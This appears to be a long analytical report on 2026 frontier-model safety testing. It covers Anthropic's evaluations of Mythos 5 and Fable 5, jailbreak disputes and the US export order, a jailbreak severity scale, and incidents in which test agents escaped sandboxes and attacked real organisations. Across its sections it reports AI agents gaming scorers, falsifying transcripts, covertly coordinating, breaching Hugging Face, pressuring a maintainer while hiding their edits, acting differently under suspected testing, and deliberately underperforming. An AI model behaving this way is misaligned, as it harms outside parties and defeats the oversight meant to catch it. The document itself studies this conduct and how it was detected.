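Anthropic also discovered that the same test's results depended on which type of processor each run happened to get, a fault that had affected every earlier run. When it repeated the test in June with the hardware held constant, the score for Mythos Preview rose from 42 to 61, which meant the published figure had been about 30% too low.

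Outsiders have fewer chances to catch such errors, and they often test a version that the public never gets, as METR and AISI's cyber team did with Mythos 5. Tests of an early checkpoint will most likely understate what a model can do, as happened with Mythos Preview. They can make its conduct look better or worse than it is, because later training may introduce a fault or remove one.

Safeguards can also change after release. By June 11, two days after the release, Anthropic had changed how Fable 5's safeguard against helping with frontier AI development worked. An outside test result applies to the version the tester had, so after a change somebody has to repeat at least part of the test to know whether the result still holds.

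### A model that recognises the test

In one simulated pharmacy, Mythos 5 found a prescription for the blood thinner warfarin at ten times the normal dose. The pharmacy's system was about to dispense it automatically, with no pharmacist on duty. In its reasoning, the model called this "a classic agentic safety test" and considered what the correct behaviour would be for the evaluation. It decided to alert someone and not to interfere with the prescription. That choice is defensible, but the run can't show what the model would do in a pharmacy it believed was real.

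This is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Because a model may notice a test without mentioning it, Anthropic did not rely on counting such remarks and used three other measures on Mythos 5:

- **Probes** look for a pattern in the model's internal activity. Researchers record the activity on pairs of texts, such as one about an AI undergoing testing and one about an AI in an ordinary conversation. The difference between the two gives a direction, and they check how strongly later activity points that way.
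- **Natural language autoencoders** turn samples of internal activity into written explanations. A grader then counts how many of the explanations refer to being tested.
- **Follow-up questions** ask the model, after the scenario has ended, how likely it was to be a test. This can overstate the problem, because the model may not have thought about it until someone asked.

All three measures showed high awareness of being tested in Anthropic's automated behaviour tests. Awareness was lowest in scenarios that Anthropic had built from real coding sessions. These scenarios scored much like genuine use on the probes, but the other two measures still showed a clear difference. The measures agreed only weakly about which scenarios the model had recognised as tests. They may capture different kinds of awareness, or some of them may be poor measures.

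Mythos 5 picked out the real record in 84% of AISI's pairs. If it guessed at random whenever it did not know, it knew the answer in 68% of them. As a rough estimate, if a model recognised 68% of its tests and behaved perfectly in those, the tests would show about a third of its true rate of misconduct, though a common fault would still show up.

The calculation is too optimistic if the model is best at recognising the tests that matter most. Anthropic found some evidence for this, since awareness of being tested rose on every measure as scenarios became more suspicious. On the other hand, AISI asked the model directly which record was real, and the model may recognise fewer tests when nobody asks.

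Anthropic also tried to suppress the model's awareness of being tested to see whether its behaviour got worse. It slightly weakened three related directions in the model's internal activity during 200 scenarios, most chosen because the model tended to mention testing in them. One direction came from texts about AI systems that behave differently when someone is watching. Weakening it reduced the remarks about testing and increased misconduct. The model became more willing to accept permission that it could not verify and to bypass steps that required approval. Power-seeking and help with weapons stayed rare. The model often still noted a concern in its reasoning but went ahead, so Anthropic suggested that awareness affects whether the model acts on a concern more than whether it notices one.

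The experiment suggests that Mythos 5 behaves somewhat better when it suspects a test, but it doesn't reliably show how much better. Anthropic also weakened five directions that had nothing to do with testing, such as one for the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving. Weakening some of these changed misconduct by a similar amount, so part of the increase may have come from weakening any direction, whether or not it was related to testing. The other two test-related directions had smaller and less consistent effects.

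Anthropic thinks evaluation awareness is unlikely to have seriously distorted its overall assessment. Its best argument is that earlier Claude models have behaved in real use much as its tests predicted. The incidents with Mythos Preview in the spring, which a 24-hour review had missed, are an awkward exception. Anthropic can also use its own staff's coding sessions to build realistic tests of some of the conduct that worries it most, such as tampering with safeguards.

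For other dangers, Anthropic has no real records to compare with the test results. A model in a real emergency might also suspect a test, in which case its behaviour in tests would be a fair guide. If it didn't, the tests could mislead. Anthropic can't yet say which is true.

A model might also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test. To look for this, Anthropic had Mythos Preview grade 2,440 records from tests of dangerous capabilities, and a researcher read the nine it flagged. None showed the final Mythos 5 holding back. In eight, the helpful-only version expressed doubts about a harmful task, and in two of those it reasoned about not trying very hard. Anthropic acknowledges that this was a light check. If a model failed on purpose without writing about it, the grader could easily have mistaken the failure for a lack of ability.

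### Rare acts, long sessions and many agents

Tests miss some bad behaviour because it is rare. Anthropic's monitoring of a later model, Mythos 5.1, found that it took unwanted shortcuts to finish users' tasks in fewer than 0.01% of the completions checked. At a rate of 0.01%, a test with 2,000 completions would have an 82% chance of containing no examples, while a million completions in real use would contain about 100.

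In theory, a model could misbehave so seldom that a test would probably miss it. To see whether models can control their behaviour this finely, Anthropic asked them to take a harmless action 1% of the time and sampled each set-up 4,000 times. Mythos 5 took the action less than 1% of the time when it was given a random string to base its choice on or told to make one up. In the other set-ups it never took the action. This is mildly reassuring, but a model could also wait for a recognisable cue, which doesn't require such control.

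Other problems need time to develop. In a session of more than 400 turns, one Anthropic employee asked Mythos 5 to watch a software release. The model checked for only one type of error and reported that everything looked healthy. An hour later, it still found no reason to reverse the change. Once the fault was obvious, the model underestimated the number of errors by a factor of 20. A short test might have caught the first careless report, but not the later mistakes that built on it.

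Anthropic's staff also saw copies of the model interfere with each other's work. In one case, a Mythos 5 session overwrote work that a parallel session had saved to the same place. In another, several agents that shared computing resources used aggressive tactics against one another to finish their own maths problems. The damage was small, but a test of one agent working alone can't produce this kind of conflict. Customers who run large groups of agents may discover such problems before any tester does.

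### What imperfect safeguards can still do

A long attack has to get past Fable 5's classifiers repeatedly, which helps the defender. If each of 32 steps had an independent 90% chance of getting through, the whole attack would get through only about 3% of the time. Attackers can retry, but each block gives the developer another chance to notice them. The defender loses this advantage if someone finds a method that works reliably at every step, so AISI's continuing work on long tasks mattered more than its first success with single questions.

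Low-effort attackers are also the most numerous, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful for stopping unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, even though their own attacks beat every filter they tried. Strong safety training can hold up against a more capable attacker, as it did in the early Llama models that Panfilov and colleagues studied. Some of those models also refused harmless requests, and Anthropic accepted a similar drawback with Fable 5's broad classifiers.

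Monitoring after release covers part of what testing misses, because it works on real requests. Jones and colleagues suggest applying their forecasts to live traffic, where a developer could track how close the most dangerous prompts are to succeeding and act before one does. The developer could also update the forecast as users changed their habits, which would make unrepresentative test prompts less of a problem. Anthropic has likewise promised to quickly repair a universal jailbreak that becomes public. However, a developer can repair only the jailbreaks it learns about, and a careful attacker will try to keep a working one secret.

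Anthropic believes that a highly sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It does not think that such states are currently making this a priority. If anyone did steal the weights, the classifiers would be gone, and Anthropic could neither monitor how the stolen model was used nor update it.

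## June and July 2026: how findings were reported, disputed and acted on

Outsiders who tested Fable 5 before its release reported to Anthropic first. Anthropic's specialists in each type of risk write up the evidence, colleagues comment on it, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final judgement about risk. Anthropic says in the system card that outsiders' findings contribute to these judgements and to the decision to launch, but doesn't explain how much each finding influenced them.

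Anthropic also decides what the public reads. For the cyber tests, it printed AISI's conclusions in AISI's own words and set them apart from the rest of the text, so nobody could soften them by paraphrase. For the biology tests, it wrote its own summary of the Deloitte panel's views. Anthropic chose where to put AISI's excerpt in a card of more than 300 pages, and readers can't tell whether Anthropic left out anything AISI sent.

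The choice of which outside findings to include matters most in the executive summary, which is all that many people will read. Anthropic names two outside organisations in it, METR and Gray Swan, both for favourable results, and leaves out AISI's least favourable findings. It describes the cyber safeguards as extremely difficult to break, without mentioning AISI's quick jailbreak for single questions. It also describes Mythos 5's conduct as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's, without mentioning AISI's sabotage test, in which Mythos 5 did much worse.

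### Simula's criticism of the card

Simula made a similar complaint after comparing the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its researchers wrote that Anthropic had reported several safety regressions "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". They saw this as the clearest sign that Anthropic had presented the model more favorably than the evidence supported. Their main example was AISI's sabotage test.

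The criticism is fair for that test, but Simula's summary makes the result sound worse than it was. It describes Mythos 5 as about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research, without mentioning that this figure applies only to continuing sabotage that AISI had planted, or that AISI tested an unfinished checkpoint. Simula also lists weaker handling of self-harm among the regressions, but Anthropic did mention that regression in the executive summary.

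Simula's other main finding was that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest results. Some depend on Anthropic's private test software, on very large computing budgets or on settings that the public API doesn't offer. For example, Anthropic built one of the cyber tests, in which the model looks for new flaws from about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects. It ran the test on Mythos 5 with the safeguards off, a version that only vetted partners can use. Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google, and credited Anthropic with giving more detail than either about how its models compare with competitors'.

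Simula objected to a safeguard that reduced the model's performance on advanced tasks without notifying users. This was apparently the first version of the safeguard against helping with frontier AI development, which Anthropic replaced on June 11 with one that passes requests to an Opus model. The card's executive summary described the risk from misaligned behaviour as "low" for two weeks, until Anthropic changed it to "very low" on June 25 to match the detailed assessment.

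### A public claim within days

Shortly after Fable 5's public launch, a well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots on X and claimed to have got past the model's restrictions on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. An Anthropic spokesperson denied in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* that this was a jailbreak of the safety systems. Anthropic said that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. The company also reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had got truly dangerous content past the safeguards.

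The only evidence for this denial comes from Anthropic, which has the usage records. The denial also depends on a narrow definition. The spokesperson argued that Pliny had only persuaded the model not to refuse, which doesn't switch off the separate classifiers. This difference matters because the classifiers are the main protection against the worst uses. But when Anthropic listed Fable 5's safeguards three weeks later, it included the model's training to refuse. By then Anthropic also had a category for minor jailbreaks, which Pliny's would probably have fitted.

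### Amazon's report and the order of June 12

Amazon researchers were testing Fable 5 in the same week and documented a way past its safeguards that got the model to identify software flaws. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of Amazon's side, based partly on two people familiar with the company. By this account, Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call scheduled for another purpose. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. He added that he was also worried about the cyber abilities of other companies' models.

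Amazon has confirmed little of this. A spokesperson said that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, which gave it a financial reason not to harm the company. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, noted that it was still unclear why Amazon had tested the safeguards or when it first contacted Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026), a Reuters report, describes Jassy as one of several technology leaders who raised concerns that week.

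On Friday, June 12, three days after the launch, the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models. The formal order, an export control, reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern Time. It barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 pm it had shut off both models for everyone. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, a US official confirmed the order.

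The two sides disagree about the hours before it:

- **Whether Anthropic refused to act.** David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that the administration then issued the order reluctantly, as Fortune (2026) reported. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.
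- **How much warning it had.** People close to Anthropic describe a 90-minute deadline. A senior White House official told Politico that officials had begged the company for hours, according to We Got This Covered. The same official said that the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings.
- **Whether the government had approved the launch.** Anthropic says that it had explicit approval. An administration official told Axios that Anthropic knew someone could jailbreak the model and released it anyway.

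The last two statements could both be true, since Anthropic had said openly at launch that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible.

Amazon's finding was probably not the only reason for the order. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released. This would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which already lacked the cyber safeguards that Amazon had bypassed.

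### How serious the finding was

On the evening of the order, Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the order. It also wrote that the flaws shown in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

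Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave more detail at the end of the month. Fable 5 had identified a number of flaws and had written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. All eight models it listed, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models.

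Anthropic ran these comparisons itself, but it also asked Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security and a former government adviser, to review Amazon's report. She judged that Amazon had shown ordinary defensive work, not a meaningful bypass. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter that called for an end to the controls and argued that other models could do similar work. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by thezvi, quotes Moussouris as writing that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report. The letter therefore shows what many experts thought of the order and of AI models in general, but adds little evidence about Amazon's experiment.

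The comparison's value also depends on how hard the flaws were to find. According to Moussouris, the researchers had used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. If those flaws were easy, every competent model would find them, and the test couldn't distinguish Fable 5 from weaker models. Testing whether the jailbreak gave access to the abilities that had alarmed Anthropic in the spring would require flaws that only a model like Mythos 5 can find, and Anthropic reports no such test. Its evidence shows that Amazon's examples did little to help attackers, but not that the same method would have been harmless on harder targets.

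The exploit demonstration is also awkward for Anthropic, which describes what the jailbreak unlocked as "routine defensive cybersecurity work". Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5's classifiers should stop, and says in the same published list that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The harm was probably small, because this exploit was simple enough for Haiku 4.5, but the safeguards were meant to prevent this kind of output.

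### A new classifier and the return of Fable 5

Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend. By June 16 the talks had ended without a deal, but they resumed. On June 26 the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had worked with the government on a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the specific method in over 99% of cases, and that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. (CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* gives the figure as 99.9%, more than Anthropic claimed.) Anthropic did not publish the number of trials or any results for variations on the method. If exactly 99% of attempts failed and each was independent, someone who tried 100 times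 would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

The classifier also flags more harmless requests during everyday coding and debugging. To block something it considered nearly harmless, Anthropic made its product worse for ordinary programmers. Moussouris had predicted something like this when she wrote that nobody could meaningfully fix the problem and that any attempt would make the model less useful to defenders. If Anthropic's figure is right, she was too pessimistic about blocking this particular method, but she was right that the model would become less useful.

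According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic gives no numbers or methods for these tests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", which confirms the approval but not CAISI's reported view of the safeguards. If CAISI did think so highly of the old safeguards, its view is hard to reconcile with an order that other officials justified by saying those safeguards were weak.

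Some critics objected mainly to the way the government had acted. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers that Congress had not designed for publicly accessible AI systems. CyberScoop reported that Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, called the episode an example of the risks of ad hoc policymaking. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a legal process with clear technical grounds.

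### A scale for jailbreaks

The dispute had lasted nearly three weeks, partly because there was no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

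Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add the scores to get a provisional level. The table applies these axes to Amazon's finding, based on the published accounts.

| Axis | What raises the score | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have | None, if Anthropic's comparison is right |
| Breadth | The same method works on many targets or kinds of attack | Several flaws, but an exploit demonstration for only one |
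| Ease of weaponization | Turning the method into an attack takes little effort or skill with language models | Easy for finding flaws; Moussouris describes several manual steps after that |
| Discoverability | The method is public or easy to find | Confidential at first, but in the press by June 15 |

Assessors score capability gain first, and a score of zero ends the assessment at CJS-0, however easy or well known the method is. Otherwise, they can raise the provisional level if they think the formula understates the danger, for instance because the model revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, but they can never lower it.

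Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a common piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak serious. A jailbreak that produced the same result today would rate CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw and the attacker would gain nothing.

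On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would also have been CJS-0. Officials who accepted that rating would have had little reason to recall the model over the jailbreak alone. But they might not have accepted it, because they believed the bypass gave access to dangerous abilities. The dispute would then have been over the capability-gain score, who should run the comparison, and how difficult the flaws used in it should be. Under the draft, assessors can raise a finding's level if no fix is likely soon, which was Moussouris's view of this jailbreak. The draft doesn't specify whether they can do this after a zero has ended the scoring.

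Measuring against existing tools makes sense, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new does little harm. But those tools can include the company's own models, as did five of the eight with which Anthropic reproduced the exploit. A company that releases a stronger model therefore lowers the score of later jailbreaks that unlock the same ability. An attack could be rated harmless because the industry had already made the same help widely available.

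### Who should grade the findings

A developer has good reasons to assess jailbreaks itself, since it has the usage records and the unprotected model and can act quickly. Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, and to have staff watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

But Anthropic also has a great deal to lose from a high score. When the order arrived, it had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed to list its shares. The rule against lowering a level applies only to the final step, so an assessor who wants a low result can still give low scores on the four axes, especially on capability gain, where a zero determines the result.

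On June 30, Anthropic wrote that all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by then were minor, meaning they had unlocked nothing in the core of what it wants to block. The answers AISI got about exploiting flaws with its jailbreak may have been too basic to matter, but AISI did not publish them, so outsiders can't check Anthropic's rating.

It would be better if the person who reports a jailbreak also scored it, with a third party to settle large differences. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from Mozilla's bug-bounty programme for AI, already provides an outside score from 0 to 10, based on how many models and companies a method affects, how many subjects it works on and how dangerous the results are. A method that worked on every company's models would score highly for breadth there, but could score low on Anthropic's scale if the help it unlocked was already easy to obtain.

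### Routes for uninvited researchers

Amazon could report its finding to Anthropic as a partner and to the Treasury Secretary by phone, neither of which most people who find a jailbreak can do. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of the model.

Developers' existing channels differ in what they ask for and allow, as Longpre and colleagues found in their survey, which predates the new programme.

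| Channel | Anonymous reports | Required fields | Coordinates with other organisations | Public disclosure possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Yes | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Google's AI reward programme | No | 8–9 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | No | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's form for reporting content | No | 6–9 | No | No |

Many of the AI researchers interviewed didn't know about the companies' reporting channels, particularly those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Someone whose attack works on several companies' models has to fill in a different form for each. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations and found that people submitting reports want short forms, while those receiving them want enough detail to act on, such as the exact model version and whether the person reached it through the website, the API or another company's product.

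Their proposed solution, FLARE-AI, is an open-source reporting system with six required fields. It asks further questions only when earlier answers make them relevant, and produces a standard machine-readable report. Reporters can download the report or send it to several developers, security coordinators and public AI incident databases at once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took part in developing the system.

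A system like this would have addressed one problem in June. Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence and that it had to work out which report had prompted the order. If Amazon had sent Anthropic and the government the same dated document, they could at least have argued about the same facts. They might still have disagreed about how serious the finding was. Sending a working jailbreak to more recipients also makes a leak more likely.

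Legal protection for researchers is less developed. Possessing some material, such as images of child sexual abuse, can be illegal whatever the reason, so a researcher who saves it as evidence may commit a crime. Only one of the 12 systems in the survey gave people reporting problems guidance on this. Anthropic's two announcements of its HackerOne programme contain no promise to refrain from suing researchers or closing their accounts, though the programme's own terms may. Researchers who worry about a lawsuit or a closed account have a reason to stay anonymous or to report nothing.

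### An uninvited test with 7,826 harmful requests

The largest published test of Fable 5 from outside Anthropic's programme came from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. Franco, in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), used a weaker AI model to attack Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 automatically through an ordinary API, with no human expert. The 7,826 requests covered ten areas of harm, including misinformation, privacy, cybersecurity and child safety. Five AI models from different companies then judged the apparent successes, and Franco counted an answer as harmful only if at least four of them agreed.

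Fable 5 gave 620 confirmed harmful answers and Opus 4.8 gave 1,315. Those totals aren't directly comparable, because one set of attacks on Fable 5 covered only 27 of the 55 subcategories. On the two kinds of attack that Franco ran in full against both models, the success rates were 2.72% for Fable 5 and 5.76% for Opus 4.8. Attacks that used fixed templates succeeded in only 17 of 46,956 attempts on Fable 5. Attacks that adapted to the model's replies succeeded much more often, usually within one or two revisions.

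At a rate of 2.72%, the 2,000 submissions to Anthropic's private bounty would have produced about 54 successes instead of none. But the bounty required complete cyberattack tasks, while Franco counted harmful text on any subject, so the two results don't conflict. Fable 5's new classifiers don't cover most of those subjects. On exploit development and ransomware, which they do cover, Franco's success rate against Fable 5 was close to zero. Misinformation was a weak area. The study supports Anthropic's claims about its cyber safeguards but shows that the model is much easier to misuse in other areas.

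Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 came largely from answering less often. In the most effective kind of attack, Fable 5 responded to 56.1% of attempts and Opus 4.8 to 91.0%. Among the requests each model answered, attacks succeeded at almost equal rates, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. This would be expected if Fable 5 were protected mainly by blocking requests, but Franco's figures don't separate the classifiers' blocks from the model's own refusals.

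The counts also depend heavily on the judges. An earlier version of the work, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models*, used a majority vote of three judges and reported 702 harmful answers from Fable 5 and 1,620 from Opus 4.8. The stricter panel of five reduced those figures by 12% and 19%. Its members still disagreed widely. The share of answers a judge rated harmful, out of all those it saw, ranged from 20% to 66.5%. None of the judges had to consider whether an answer gave an attacker anything new, so many of the 620 might rate as merely informational on a scale like Anthropic's.

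Franco later ran the same two kinds of attack on Fable 5.1, the model's successor, and 8.19% succeeded. That was a higher rate than for either older model, though part of the increase may be due to the use of a newer attacking model.

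## July and August 2026: tests that reached real targets

A week after Fable 5 returned, AI agents that OpenAI was testing began to break out of their test environment. Within days they had entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had switched off its classifiers and was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model must attack a program through one specified flaw. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

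OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox with no internet access. But the sandboxes shared a server that supplied software packages, and the agents used it to post messages to one another. They also reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in the server's software. Between July 10 and 13, they got into Hugging Face with login credentials left exposed online. They took control of parts of its production system and downloaded four private code repositories.

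Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, attributes the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity inside its own network, and a day later staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the intrusion. So OpenAI learned, a week after the attack had ended, that its own test was responsible.

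OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In May, agents in training left each other notes on the package server, and an internal team saw some of this activity, as well as forbidden internet access. On June 27, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the server as a message board, and the on-call team advised that the run could continue. On July 5, after the server crashed, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about and resumed cyber tests on July 7. A day later, agents had a new message board. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood how significant the agents' communication was.

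Faulty tasks were probably a major cause of the trouble. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, and some of these may be impossible. Yet these unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with a larger reasoning budget were also more likely to join in.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions and on a period, June 26 to July 13. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but after they pointed out gaps in their data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion,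 which would over-represent the attackers. But on the last visit it supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, regardless of what they did there.

With these, METR could establish the scale of the incident fairly well. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 agents joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly took part, although they recognised that it was outside their task. To check how complete its transcripts were, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. It concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity.

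The agents' goal is less certain. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions, but METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. They had already obtained answers by cheating and wrongly expected the scorer to check how they got them. If METR is right, hiding the solutions better would do little to prevent similar attacks.

METR's version is more detailed, but people read only a small part of the evidence for it. The transcripts were so long that the team had most of them read by GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. METR noticed that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. One of its summaries did not make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. METR did not catch Sol lying, but isn't confident it would have. The agents had also falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, about 7%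 of the total, apparently as small tests of a way to fool the scorer.

The agreement put much of what outsiders might want to know out of scope: the events in May, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response, and how training had produced the behaviour. METR could not run the research model itself. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says that any other important removals are noted in the text. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It wrote that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected its judgement calls during drafting, but it stands by its conclusions.

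CrowdStrike, a security firm that OpenAI hired as an adviser, checked key findings. The public therefore has OpenAI's own account of the missed warnings and the repairs, but no independent one.

### Anthropic searches its own records

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found six in which models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Irregular, the security firm that also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, had built the test environments. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a connection was open, and by Anthropic's account neither company knew.

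Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target and reached several hundred rows of production data. Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. An internal research model broke into a third organisation but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, OpenAI reported a case much like the Opus 4.7 one, also in a test by Irregular. A source told Axios that the internet access was meant to make the tests realistic and that the companies had not fully agreed on how the tests should run.

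US Representative Casar's office pressed Anthropic in a letter to say whether it could affirm that these three incidents were the only ones. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic noticed some that its search had missed and found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. METR is to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. This arrangement is much broader than the one it had at OpenAI.

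Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it had called them closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because the models had written that everything they saw was simulated. For its later assessment, Anthropic (2026) restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original session and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the preceding session were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had favoured the interpretation that let it continue, and that the company should not have inferred the model's beliefs from the model's statements. The same caution applies to the motives METR found in the written reasoning of OpenAI's agents.

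### AISI's agents target real people

From July 25 to 28, UK AISI had the same problem in tests where it had deliberately given agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted two cyber ranges, one established and one new. AISI had turned off the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. No agent escaped its sandbox or attacked AISI's own systems.

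In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, which it seems to have mistaken for part of the exercise. It invented people to vouch for the code and pressured the project's maintainer. When someone objected in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, although the agent briefly had access to an isolated environment where a stranger who was suspicious of the code had opened it. The activity had gone on for about three days when AISI's general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic on July 28, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

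Unsanctioned actions occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs and 1 of Sol's 35. If the two models were equally prone to them and the runs were independent, a split at least this lopsided against Mythos 5 would occur by chance about one time in 60. The runs weren't independent, however, so the evidence that Mythos 5 is more prone to such actions than Sol is weaker than the raw counts suggest. One agent left accounts and messages that later agents found and used, and according to OpenAI, one of Sol's two actions used an access token that another lab's agent had left in public.

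AISI partly blames its own test design. It had not told the agents to limit their use of the internet or to leave real people alone, and nobody was watching the runs live. It had judged open access acceptable for weaker models and did not revisit that decision soon enough. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

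Willison (2026) called the outcome "entirely unsurprising", given the open network and the missing classifiers. AISI had indeed put no technical barrier in the way. But internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests, and AISI says it had never before seen an agent try to manipulate real people. So the model's conduct is part of the explanation, unless AISI's audit of its past tests finds earlier cases.

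| | OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | Anthropic's tests with Irregular | AISI's cyber ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access that the tester intended | None | None | Open |
| How agents got online | Through unknown flaws | Through a connection left open by mistake | Through the access AISI gave them |
| Who found out | Hugging Face, then OpenAI a week later | Anthropic, in a search of old records | AISI, after about three days |
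| Effect on outsiders | Loss of credentials, internal data and private code | Break-ins at real organisations | No lasting harm found |

### What containment costs

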